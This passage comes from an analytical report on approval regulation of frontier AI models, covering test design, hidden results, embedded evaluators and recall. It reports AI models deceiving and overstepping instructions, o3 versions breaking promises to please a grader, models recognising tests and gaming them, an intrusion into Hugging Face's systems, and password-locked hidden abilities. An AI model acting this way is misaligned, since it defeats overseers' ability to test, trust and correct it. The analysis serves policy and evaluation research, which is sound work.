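However, there is no sign that the government would have refused this model, even if it had known what OpenAI knew. The June order directs officials to test for cyber capability, but Jain's reasons were deception and overstepping instructions, which a cyber benchmark might not measure.

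OpenAI also had its own reasons for the decision, which Jain attributed to the company's safety bar. Customers who let an AI model act for them do not want one that lies about what it has done. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July, which gave the company more reason to avoid another incident. If a customer's losses led to a lawsuit, test results showing that OpenAI had known about the problem would be damaging evidence.

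A veto can change the decision only if the developer would otherwise want to release the model. Suppose, with invented figures, that launching GPT-6.1 would bring in an extra $600 million before its successor replaced it, and that OpenAI expected $800 million in losses from accidents, lawsuits and lost trust. It would shelve the model even without a regulator. If the expected losses were only $500 million, it would gain $100 million by launching. A 60 per cent chance of refusal would reduce the expected gain to $40 million, and spending a further $50 million on testing would make the launch not worth attempting. The threat of a veto therefore best explains a decision to shelve a model when the developer expected to gain little from launching it.

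On the public evidence, internal standards and reputation explain the case better than the veto does, because they match the faults that OpenAI described. Liability could have had the same effect, but less evidence connects it to this decision. The explanations can also overlap. OpenAI might have raised its internal standards because it feared another intervention like the one in June, and outsiders would then see only an internal safety decision.

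Dated documents could distinguish between these explanations. If OpenAI had adopted the relevant limits on deception before June and applied them in the same way to earlier models, that would be evidence for internal standards. If it had tightened them after the action against Anthropic, or if its staff had discussed a likely refusal, the veto would look more important. Advice from lawyers or insurers about possible claims would be evidence for liability. It would also help to know whether the government had seen the model. If any of the 28 withheld letters and emails, dated from 25 June to 17 September, cleared partners for GPT-6.1, that would mean officials had been willing to let at least some customers have it.

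How OpenAI used the model afterwards is also evidence of its motives. Jain said the company wanted its development to be safe inside the company as well as for users. If OpenAI also restricted its own staff's use of GPT-6.1, a veto over public release would explain little of that restriction. If it kept using the model freely, fear of outside consequences would be a more plausible motive, though OpenAI could have feared customers or courts as easily as the government.

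A single case will probably never settle the matter. Researchers would need to know how often each developer shelved models before and after June 2026, and to compare models the framework covers with those it doesn't. A rise in cancellations only among covered models would be good evidence that the veto was the cause, provided those models had not also become more dangerous. Nobody outside the companies can now count the cancellations. OpenAI confirmed this one only after The Wall Street Journal reported it.

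## What test results must reveal, and whether AI tests do

A regulator can set a strict standard and keep to it but still learn very little if the results it sees hardly depend on whether the product is good. Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff (2009), in *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence*, assume "observable, unbiased and non-anticipable experiments", meaning that the regulator sees every result, the test is not biased towards a pass or a fail, and the firm cannot predict the result any better than its knowledge of the product allows.

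Drug trials meet these conditions fairly well, partly because a molecule does not change its effects because it is in a trial, and a company cannot find out how a large trial will end without running it. An AI model can behave differently when it is being tested, and its developer can find out the result beforehand.

### Hidden, biased and predictable results

Suppose a weak product passes a test 5 per cent of the time. If the firm runs the test ten times in private and reports only the best result, the chance that it has a pass to report is

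1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40.

The table shows how this affects 100 products, 40 of which are good and pass 80 per cent of the time. The last row shows a biased test that passes 40 per cent of weak products on a single try.

| | Good products that pass | Weak products that pass | Share of passing products that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test, seen by the regulator | 32 | 3 | 91% |
| Best of ten hidden tests | 40 | 24 | 62% |
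| One biased test | 32 | 24 | 57% |

In all three cases the regulator receives the same paperwork, a single pass on a test that supposedly stops 95 per cent of weak products. If it knew about the ten tries, it could require a result that a weak product achieves only 0.5 per cent of the time, which would bring the chance of a weak product passing at least once back to about 5 per cent. It could also guess that the nine missing results were failures. So the regulator can cope with some missing results if it knows how many tests were run, which is one reason to register trials before they start.

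Hidden tries are less of a threat when each one is expensive. Tetenov showed that a drug company that pays the full price of every trial gains nothing by repeating it. But most of the cost of an AI test can come from writing the questions and building the software, so running it again can be cheap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first run costs $5 million, each further run costs $50,000, and approval is worth $100 million. If a weak model has a 5% chance of passing each run, its developer breaks even on average with one try but can expect to make about $35 million with ten.

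The 40 per cent figure assumes that the tries are independent, but a model often gives similar answers to the same questions. A developer would therefore gain more by varying the prompts or the scoring rule between runs and reporting the best result than by repeating the same test.

Bias in a test does no harm if the regulator knows its size, because the regulator can correct for it. If the regulator doesn't know, a bigger test will not help, because repetition averages out random error, but a test that scores weak products too high will do so every time.

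Predictable results undermine the C/R rule. In the earlier example, the trial cost $10 million and approval was worth $100 million. A firm that could rehearse that trial for almost nothing would pay for the official one only when it knew the drug would pass, and would make $90 million each time. To deter the firm, the trial would have to cost as much as approval was worth, because a penalty for failing would have no effect on a firm that never failed.

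This is an inference from the C/R rule, but it matters a great deal for AI because a developer can run any published test on its own computers before the official one. Keeping the questions secret means the developer can still fail. Secrecy gives only partial protection, though, if the developer can write a close imitation of the test.

### When the firm designs the test

Even a test that meets all three conditions can be nearly worthless if the firm chooses which test to run. Economists call this Bayesian persuasion, after a 2011 model by Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow.

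Suppose 30 of every 100 products are good, and neither the firm nor the regulator knows which. The regulator approves a product if it is at least 50 per cent sure that the product is good. Without a test it would approve none, and with a perfect test it would approve 30. But the firm can get more approved by using a test that passes every good product and 3/7 of the 70 weak ones. Then 30 good and 30 weak products pass, the regulator is exactly 50 per cent sure that each is good, and it approves all 60.

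In general, if a share p of products are good and the regulator approves at belief b, the firm can let through a share

p(1 − b) / [b(1 − p)]

of the weak ones, and it wins approval with probability p/b. Here these are 3/7 and 60 per cent.

The firm has not lied or hidden anything. The regulator knows the design, sees the result and understands that half of the products that pass are weak. It approves them because at 50 per cent it expects no loss, but it expects no gain either, and would do equally well by banning every product. Henry and Ottaviani's regulator is in the same position when the firm makes a single request.

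An AI developer could easily run a test of this kind. To show that a model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks, the developer could test whether it succeeds within a fixed budget of computing time. A safe model would fail at the attacks on any budget, and so pass the test. A dangerous model might also fail on a small budget, since the AI Security Institute found that recent models make good use of much larger ones. By choosing the budget, the developer chooses what share of dangerous models look safe. This example illustrates the theory and is not a finding about any company's tests.

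*Designing persuasive experiments* (Adusumilli and Vemulapati, 2026) proposes that the regulator judge the design before the test begins. The firm may propose any experiment whose expected benefit to society reaches a minimum. In the example, if each good product approved counts as +1 and each weak one as −1, a perfect test scores 30 per 100 products and the firm's favourite test scores 0. If the regulator requires at least 20, the firm can let through no more than 10 of the 70 weak products. It then wins approval 40 per cent of the time instead of 60.

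The regulator only has to commit to accepting any design that meets the minimum. It does not need to know the cost of the test or the value of approval to the firm, both of which firms have reason to misstate. Adusumilli and Vemulapati suggest setting the minimum at the benefit that a conventional randomised trial would achieve. In simulations based on past clinical trials, their designs reached the same benefit with 48 per cent fewer patients on average, mainly because a trial could stop once the answer was clear enough. The reduction would save a company nearly $6 million.

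However, the regulator has to know roughly how many products are good. If only 15 of the 100 were good, the design expected to yield a benefit of 20 would yield about 3. A drug regulator can estimate the number of good products from decades of trials. A frontier AI regulator has few past models to learn from, and there is no agreement about which of them should have been refused.

### A menu of tests

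The persuasion example also leaves out what the firm privately knows about its product. The firm might reveal this knowledge by its choice of test, if the regulator offers the right choices. In *Delegating Experiments*, Wittbrodt and Yoder (2025) study a regulator that can only decide which experiments it will accept. It cannot pay firms or promise to approve on weaker evidence than it would like.

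An invented example shows how a menu works. Approval is worth $100 million to the firm. As in the Henry and Ottaviani example, the regulator gains 1 from a good approval and loses 2 from a weak one, so it must be at least two-thirds sure. Half of all firms are confident, with a 50 per cent chance that their product is good, and the other half are doubtful, with a 25 per cent chance. The regulator accepts either of two tests:

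| | Demanding test | Cheap test |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $28 million | $7 million |
| Good products that pass | 95% | 40% |
| Weak products that pass | 5% | 2% |
| Confident firm's expected profit | $22 million | $14 million |
| Doubtful firm's expected profit | −$0.5 million | $4.5 million |

Confident firms choose the demanding test because they expect to have a good product, and the test rarely fails those. Doubtful firms choose the cheap one because they will probably fail anyway. The regulator can therefore tell them apart before it sees any results. The outcomes for 400 products, 200 from each kind of firm, are:

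| Tests the regulator accepts | Good products approved | Weak products approved | Regulator's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demanding only | 95 | 5 | 85 |
| Cheap only | 60 | 5 | 50 |
| Either | 115 | 8 | 99 |

Wittbrodt and Yoder prove that in their model the best menu always leads firms with different beliefs to choose different tests, but the drawback is that good products fail too often. In the example, the cheap test fails 60 per cent of good products. If it failed only 40 per cent at the same cost, confident firms could expect $24 million from it and would choose it too. The regulator would then lose the more informative results from the demanding test.

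For AI, a regulator might offer a choice between a long examination with access to the model's internals and a shorter test that is very hard to pass. But the regulator would learn little from the choice of a developer whose profit from approval is hundreds of times the cost of either test, because that developer would pick the test its model was more likely to pass. Offering a menu of tests also doesn't address hidden results, because the regulator in the game-theoretic model sees both the firm's choice of test and the result.

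### Unseen tests and harms without probabilities

Carpenter and Ezell describe several ways in which an AI regulator could lack information that it has in the game-theoretic models. It might know the developer but not see all of its tests, or it might judge one version of an AI model and never see a modified one. It might not know that an AI model exists at all. It might also see every test and still miss the danger because the tests fail to detect it.

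They compare AI developers with banks. US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and regulators follow hundreds of indicators for each large bank every quarter. AI developers publish inconsistent documentation and have reasons to withhold information. They may not even record some of their internal tests, and a regulator cannot obtain unrecorded results even if it demands them.

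Carpenter and Ezell's second, more fundamental objection is that nobody knows the probabilities of many AI harms, and some possible harms may not have been identified. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where the odds are known, from uncertainty, where people can list the possible events but cannot assign probabilities to them. Drug regulators mostly deal with risk in Knight's sense, as with liver damage.

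Even the most cautious models of approval have this problem. In Bates and colleagues' model, the regulator can set a safe standard without knowing how many products are weak, but it must know how often a weak product passes the test. If no test covers a particular danger, an AI model that is weak in that respect passes as often as a good one, however much the test costs.

Carpenter and Ezell point out that red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, can cover only the attacks and accidents the testers have thought of. The stress tests that banks went through before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a large enough fall in house prices. If somebody can imagine a model causing a catastrophe, Carpenter and Ezell argue, a regulator would also have to consider how people would respond to the danger. They do not conclude that it should refuse every such model.

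AI tests have an advantage over drug trials because a tester can run thousands of them in a day. That helps with harms that testers have thought of, but rare harms remain difficult to detect. If a model passes 10,000 tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be about 1 in 3,300, since a model that fails that often has a 5 per cent chance of passing them all. At that rate, a model handling 100 million requests a day would fail about 30,000 times.

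A score based on one try per question can also hide unreliability. If a safeguard stops each dangerous request 95 per cent of the time, somebody who makes the same request ten times has about a 40 per cent chance of getting through. The arithmetic is the same as for the firm with ten hidden tests. Another safeguard might always stop the same 95 per cent of requests and never stop the other 5 per cent. Both would score about 95 per cent on a test that made each request once. The tester has to repeat the requests to tell the two safeguards apart, and the regulator has to decide which kind of failure it cares about.

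### When the model responds to the test

The most serious doubt about AI tests is whether they are unbiased. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a grader, usually another program, scores the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A model can learn to do either what its developer wants or whatever the grader seems to reward. It behaves the same way in both cases as long as the grader seems to reward what the developer wants.

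Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and the other on documents saying the reverse. They then gave both copies a coding task that the model could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

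| | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early version broke its promise | 40% | 24% |
| Late version broke its promise | 87% | 9% |

The late version sided with the grader against the company's leadership in both cases, and did so far more consistently than the early version did. Across 14 coding tests, this tendency also increased on average during training.

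The study does not show that released models behave this way, because the versions it tested had no safety training and the researchers planted their beliefs. The late version broke its promise nearly 87 per cent of the time before the researchers changed its beliefs, so the striking result is how honest it became when the documents described a grader that favoured honesty. That should worry a regulator, because a safety test is also a grader that rewards honesty.

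Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 of 100 models are well behaved and pass a safety test 95 per cent of the time, while the other 60 only do what the grader rewards and pass 90 per cent of the time. A pass raises the regulator's estimate of the chance that a model is well behaved from 40 per cent to 41. By the C/R rule, the test would have to cost 90 per cent of the approval profit to deter developers of the second kind of model, even if they knew which kind they had. Repeating the test would not help, because the error is not due to chance.

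More recent models also show signs of recognising tests. Using tools that read a model's internal states, Anthropic looked for cases in which Claude Mythos 5.2 treated an audit as a test and let this affect a real choice. A judging model found strong enough signs of this in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 32 per cent for the earlier Opus 5. But the company gave little or no indication of how this changed the model's behaviour, as cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. A regulator would need to know that to correct for the bias. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its assessment's limitations the possibility that such awareness is more common than the company believes.

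That report argued that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, meaning ones that pursue goals their developer did not intend, was low as of July 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. They gave less weight to its safeguards and alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

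In the approval models' terms, the false-pass rate may therefore be high. A finding of low risk should change a regulator's mind very little if the same methods would also have produced it for a dangerous model. METR's review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, so a closer look at the company's tests might have made METR more or less confident.

Better tests are possible, such as Højmark and colleagues' method. They changed the model's beliefs by further training rather than stating in the prompt what the grader wants, because a capable model may recognise such a prompt as a test. GPT-5.5 did so in one example and gave the answer that made it look well behaved. But this kind of test requires permission to retrain copies of the model, and comparing early and late versions requires access during development, so an outside tester who only sends questions to the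 finished product can do neither.

### Whether embedded evaluators make testing observable

In late 2026 the two leading American developers began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it would show the evidence to evaluators and let them publish their conclusions. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the company cannot veto METR's reports but can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) also describes the arrangement.

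In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four evaluators: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will look for cases where models try to undermine their own training or oversight.

This kind of access is most useful against selective reporting, because an evaluator who can read the logs can count how many times the company ran a test. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes terms that let Transluce's staff examine selected internal tests, many transcripts from past training and evaluation runs, and the raw reasoning that models write before they answer. The staff may also run some tests of their own, which OpenAI would find harder to prepare for.

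Having evaluators present early in development also matters. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version could not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research has an interest in such work, but its point about timing is sound. In an approval regime with a single test just before release, the regulator would miss whatever a model did inside the company before then.

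However, OpenAI controls what the evaluators see. It approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides whether to grant their requests for more access. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) contrasts this with the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) makes the same criticism but welcomes the pilot because nobody was forcing OpenAI to run it.

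Anthropic's arrangement also has limits. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR also acknowledged that criticising a company's redactions could affect its future access.

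Publication is the weaker part of both arrangements. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers an earlier exercise at four companies, left out nothing important to its conclusions except where it said so.

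METR and Transluce may say when a company's redactions have affected their conclusions, and Apollo Research may explain the limits of its work. These rights let readers see that something is missing, but readers cannot assume that the missing part is bad for the company, because good findings can also contain trade secrets. Suppose 30 of 100 findings are bad for the company, and it removes 80 per cent of those and 40 per cent of the good ones. A removed finding then has a 46 per cent chance of being bad (24 out of 52). If the company had no legitimate reason to remove good findings, the chance would be 100 per cent.

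An example from August shows how much the missing detail can matter. According to Brinsa's commentary *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. A regulator with a cut-off at two who read only the public version would not have known that the case was borderline. METR, which read the private version for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

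Secrecy towards the public is the smaller problem for approval regulation, because a regulator can read trade secrets without publishing them, as the FDA does when it reviews a company's manufacturing data. The larger problem is that Transluce will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees the company, rather than to a regulator. Transluce also may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, including the unreleased models that an approval regulator would have to judge. If the law required evaluators to send the regulator the same findings and a log of every test, the regulator could observe most of what the game-theoretic models assume it can.

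Publishing test results would still matter to users. In Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff's model, testing for approval benefits buyers even if it barely improves the average product, because they learn more about what they are buying and switch more readily to something better. Drug labels pass on some of what the FDA learns, but an AI customer who reads only that an evaluator considers the risk low learns much less.

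## When the developer can change the product between tests

The approval models so far treat quality as fixed, so a firm can test a weak product or drop it but cannot improve it. This assumption suits drugs, because altering a drug's molecule makes it a different drug.

When drug companies resubmit an application, they mostly fix problems with something other than the molecule. *An Evaluation of US Food and Drug Administration's Program* covers 260 applications to register HIV drugs for poorer countries. The FDA sent deficiency letters about 95 of them, and one application received six. Manufacturing and chemistry made up 44 per cent of the reasons, labelling 23 per cent and factory inspections 20 per cent. Poor data are harder to fix. *New drug submissions in Canada* reports that companies withdrew 11 submissions for new drugs between December 2015 and the end of 2022, after the regulator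 found deficiencies that would have ruled out approval. Only one new drug won approval on a second submission in that period.

An AI developer can retrain the model, or tighten the safeguards around it as Anthropic did with Fable 5, and try again within weeks. It can also keep changing a model after approval.

### Repair and training to the test

A developer whose model fails can make it safer, or can train it to pass the test. Suppose a regulator tests a model with 100 dangerous requests, and the model passes if it helps with no more than two. The original model helps with 10 per cent of all dangerous requests. One developer fixes this for all kinds of dangerous requests. Another trains the model only on requests like those in the test, which make up a fifth of the dangerous requests that real users send.

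| | Original | Repaired | Trained to the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps with requests like the test's | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| Helps with other dangerous requests | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| Chance of passing | 0.2% | 92% | 92% |
| Harmful answers per million dangerous requests | 100,000 | 10,000 | 82,000 |

The two altered models have the same chance of approval, but one gives eight times as many harmful answers as the other.

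If approval is worth $10 billion, a developer would pay almost $9.2 billion to raise its chance of passing from 0.2 per cent to 92 per cent. Large profits make it hard to deter developers from submitting weak models, but here they also give developers a strong reason to improve those models. However, training a model to the test earns the same reward as a real repair. If the repair costs $100 million and training to the test costs $5 million, the developer will train to the test. If the regulator retests with dangerous requests of the other kind, a model trained to the test has only a 0.2 per cent chance of passing, and the repair is easily the better investment.

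A developer that is refused approval needs to know what went wrong so it can repair the model, but a detailed explanation also shows it what to train on. A regulator could describe the fault, such as the model helping with attacks on power grids, without revealing the test questions, as long as it has new ones for the retest.

### Where to set the pass mark when firms can improve

In *Non-Market Allocation Mechanisms*, Augias and Perez-Richet (2023) study how to select among applicants who can, at a cost, really improve rather than just train to the test. The regulator announces its rule, each firm decides how much to improve, and the regulator then sees the result without error.

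In a hypothetical example, 400 products have safety scores between 0 and 100, with steadily fewer products at higher scores. The regulator's payoff from approving a product is the product's score minus 60. A firm can raise its product's score at a cost proportional to the square of the increase. Raising it by 10 points costs a quarter of the profit from approval, and raising it by 20 costs all of it, so no firm will raise a score by more than 20 points.

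| Pass mark | Firms refused | Firms that improve to the pass mark | Firms already above it | Regulator's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 256 | 80 | 64 | 853 |
| 75 | 319 | 56 | 25 | 1,423 |
| 80 | 336 | 48 | 16 | 1,387 |

Eighty firms improve when the pass mark is 60, but only to the point where the regulator gains nothing by approving them. The best mark is about 75, well above the regulator's own standard. Firms that start between 55 and 75 improve to exactly 75, and firms already above 75 do nothing.

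Rewarding further improvement with a higher chance of approval can reduce the regulator's gain. Suppose the regulator approved half the products scoring between 70 and 85, and all those scoring higher. About 25 firms would climb to 85, but the regulator would also refuse 22 products worth approving, and firms that start at 55 would no longer find improvement worthwhile. The regulator's gain would fall to about 1,110. Augias and Perez-Richet prove that a simple pass mark beats any such scheme, provided that products do not become more common as quality rises around and above the regulator's own standard. Their proof also relies on the cost rule in the example.

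Firms far below the pass mark do not improve. A firm that starts at 50 could afford to reach 70, which the regulator would value, but 70 does not pass, so the firm stays at 50 and the regulator refuses it. A lower pass mark could lead this firm to improve enough to pass, but firms that now improve to 75 would stop at the lower mark. If improvement cost four times as much, the best pass mark would fall to about 69, and firms starting below 59 would not improve.

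Approval may be worth so much to frontier AI developers that few would give up because their model is far below the standard. The obstacle may instead be that nobody knows how to remove a particular danger. In that case, a strict standard keeps the model off the market without making it safer. If developers do know how to remove the danger, they would still have no reason to exceed the standard, except to leave a margin against an unlucky test result.

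The regulator must also be able to commit to the high mark, because it would like to approve a product that scores 70. Augias and Perez-Richet show that a separate testing body with the same aims as the regulator can solve this problem by reporting only whether a product passed. In the example, every product that fails started below 55, so a regulator that knows only that a product failed is content to refuse it.

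A pass mark is not always the best way to rate products. *Incentivizing Agents through Ratings* (Xiao 2024) studies a certifier that wants the highest average quality when buyers pay according to what they learn from a rating. Pass-fail ratings are among the best schemes if firms are more common at higher levels of ability. If firms are rarer at higher levels, and those of middling ability are scarce enough, every best scheme involves chance, such as publishing detailed assessments of only some of the products that meet the standard, chosen at random. Augias and Perez-Richet note that chance also often helps when applicants can fake their scores. There are too few frontier developers to say which pattern they fit.

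### What counts as the same model

If a product can change, the regulator has to decide when it has become a new one. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that this is easy for AI. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a narrower set of examples, can change what the model does. The software around a model, such as tools that let it browse the web or run code, can also change what it does, even if the model stays the same. But a newly trained model could be so similar to an approved one that a second full review would be wasteful.

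The definition of the product also affects what a regulator can learn after approval. The FDA can pool the experiences of thousands of patients because they all took the same molecule. If a thousand companies each adapt a model differently, an accident at one of them may reveal little about the others.

One response is to require the companies that adapt models, as well as the original developer, to obtain approval. But Carpenter and Ezell point out that these companies often have less expertise and money than the developer, and cannot see proprietary information about the model. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that regulating only these companies could make products less safe. In the paper's game, a developer first chooses how safe to make a general AI model, and a specialist then improves it for a particular use. The table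 gives the solution to the simplest version for an invented case in which the two split the revenue equally and safer products earn more.

| Minimum safety required | Safety of the general model | Safety of the final product | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 100 | 75 | 75 |
| 90, from the specialist only | 0 | 90 | 90 | 9 |
| 60 from the developer, 120 from the specialist | 60 | 120 | 84 | 84 |

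If only the specialist has to meet a standard of 90, the developer can spend nothing on safety and leave all the safety work to the specialist. The final product is then less safe than it would be with no regulation. Standards for both companies prevent this. In this example, both also earn more, because each can rely on the other to invest in safety. The higher earnings depend on customers paying for safety, which they may not do when the harm falls on other people.

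### The "Certified Safe" proposal

*Certified Safe* (2024) is more definite about what a regulator should approve. It proposes a US agency that would certify AI models much as the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft designs. The agency would regulate the model itself, not the systems or applications built from it. The rules would apply to any model whose training was planned to use more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold no model had reached when the proposal came out.

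| Stage | What the developer needs |
|---|---|
| Planning | A report of how much computing power it will use |
| Before training | Permission to train, based on the model's design, forecasts of its abilities, safety measures and security |
| During training | An agreed list of requirements for release and a plan for testing each one |
| Testing | Approval to release the model under stated conditions |
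| After release | Repeated tests, incident reports and inspections, but no routine renewal |

Approval before training is the biggest difference from drug regulation as most people imagine it. An abandoned drug can sit on a shelf without hurting anyone, but someone could steal an unreleased model, or the developer could use it internally. To get permission to train, the developer must also forecast the model's abilities at several points. If the model turns out much more capable than forecast, the regulator can demand better security or pause training.

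A developer whose model fails a requirement could offer more evidence, change the model or ask to release it for a narrower use. A developer that changed its model would have to repeat a large, representative sample of the earlier tests. This would help catch new faults caused by the change, but might miss some. If retraining made the model fail one test it had previously passed, and the developer repeated a random 70 per cent of the tests, the developer would miss the failure 30 per cent of the time. Many AI tests cost little to run again, so repeating all of them may often be practical.

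After release, a developer that wanted to fine-tune its model against a newly discovered threat would notify the agency. The model would normally stay in use, and the agency might ask for a sample of the tests to be repeated, depending on how significant the change was. *Certified Safe* gives no measure of significance, so a smaller version of Carpenter and Ezell's problem remains. The proposal says that tests should take account of the software people build around models, but that software can improve after the tests. The repeated tests after release are partly meant to catch such improvements.

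*Certified Safe* acknowledges two problems with its proposal that need significant further work. First, a developer could get one model approved and release another, or train a model to hide its abilities unless it receives a password. Second, better algorithms could let dangerous models fall below the computing threshold.

### How regulators handle changes to drugs and devices

Regulators already let companies change approved products without restarting the approval process. For drugs, *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA* (new drug application), a section of the US Code of Federal Regulations, sets requirements based on how much harm a change could do. A company needs approval in advance for a change with substantial potential to make the drug less safe or effective, such as most changes to its formula. It must normally give the FDA 30 days' notice of a moderate change, and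 it can report a minor one in its annual report. Some changes that add protection, such as a stronger warning, can take effect as soon as the FDA receives the notice.

An AI regulator could borrow that last distinction, letting developers tighten safeguards immediately but requiring approval before they loosen them. The three levels would be harder to copy, because a manufacturer can often predict from chemistry what a new ingredient will do, whereas a small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards.

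Medical devices are a closer comparison, because many now contain AI software that manufacturers want to update. Since 2022, the U.S. Code has let the FDA approve a plan for future changes along with the device. Changes that follow the plan need no new application, but the device must be safe and effective without those changes. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan for an AI-enabled device describe the changes, how the company will develop and test them, and what effects they may have.

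The statute also prevents one kind of gradual decline. Makers of many new devices get clearance by showing that theirs is equivalent to one already on sale, and they must compare it with the original version of that device, not one updated under a plan. The same rule would be useful for AI updates. If each version could be 5 per cent more dangerous than the last, the tenth update could be 63 per cent more dangerous than the original model. If the regulator compared every version with the one it first approved, the limit would stay at 5 per cent.

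A plan of this kind could let a frontier developer release routine updates quickly if they passed agreed tests, and send the rest for review. But a developer that knows the tests years in advance has time to train its models for them. The plan would therefore have to specify the dangers to be tested and the pass marks, but let the regulator change the questions.

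## Combining approval with recall and liability after release

A regulator that checks a product only before release has to rely on the evidence available then. If it can also recall the product, or if courts can make the firm pay for harm, the regulator can approve some products sooner and learn from their use, though people may be hurt in the meantime.

### What the power to recall is worth

Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2023), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, study this trade-off over two periods. The regulator first allows or blocks a product. If it allows the product, everyone learns its true effect during the first period. The regulator can then order a costly recall or leave the product on the market for the second period.

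Suppose, with invented numbers, that a product has a 60 per cent chance of being good, in which case society gains 10 a year, and a 40 per cent chance of being harmful, in which case it loses 20 a year. The first period lasts one year and the second lasts three. On average, society loses 2 a year, or 8 over the four years, so a regulator that cannot recall the product should refuse it. If the regulator can recall the product for free after the first period, society still loses 2 on average in the first year, but then keeps the product only if it is good. The second period is then worth 18 on average (0.6 × 10 × 3), so approval is worth 16 overall.

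| Cost of a recall | If the product proves harmful | Average gain from approving now |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Recall | 16 |
| 20 | Recall | 8 |
| 40 | Recall | 0 |
| 50 | Recall | −4 |
| 60 or more | Leave on the market | −8 |

If a recall costs 50, the regulator would recall a harmful product, because three more years of harm would cost 60. But it should never have approved the product. A regulator's willingness to order recalls therefore does not prove that it was right to approve early.

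The threat of recall can also keep good products off the market. Suppose another product has an 80 per cent chance of being good, with the same gains and losses. Its firm earns 1 a year and would have to pay 30 for a recall. The firm can expect to lose 2.6 (1 + 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 30), so it doesn't launch, although society would have gained 22. If the regulator promised never to recall the product, the firm would launch it and society would gain 16. Paying the firm at least 13 towards any recall would be better, because the firm would launch and the regulator would keep its power to recall the product.

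Firms can also make recalls harder on purpose. Ottaviani and Wickelgren show that a firm that can choose the cost of a recall sets it higher than is best for society. They suggest that one example may be Facebook's integration of its platform with WhatsApp, which would make a break-up more expensive. But a firm that fears a recall may also behave better in the first period to persuade the regulator that its product is harmless.

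### Testing before release and learning after it

*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2022) adds testing before release. As in Henry and Ottaviani's earlier model, the firm pays for the tests and both sides see the results. Evidence keeps arriving after release, possibly at a different speed than before. Nobody pays to collect it, but a bad product does harm in the meantime.

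The best policy sets three thresholds for the probability that the product is good. Testing stops if the probability falls to the lowest, the product is released if it rises to the highest, and a released product is recalled if it later falls to the middle one. Suppose that each year a good product brings society 1 in benefit and a bad one does 2 in harm. The product breaks even when the probability that it is good is 67 per cent, but the regulator should leave it on the market at somewhat lower probabilities because further evidence may be favourable. Under Henry and colleagues' formula, the recall threshold is 40 per cent for one speed of learning and 29 per cent if evidence arrives 2.4 times as fast.

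The firm earns the same amount, say 0.6 a year, whether its product is good or bad. Without regulation, it would release the product untested and never recall it. A good product also provides 0.4 a year in benefits to other people, and the size of this spillover largely determines which form of regulation works best.

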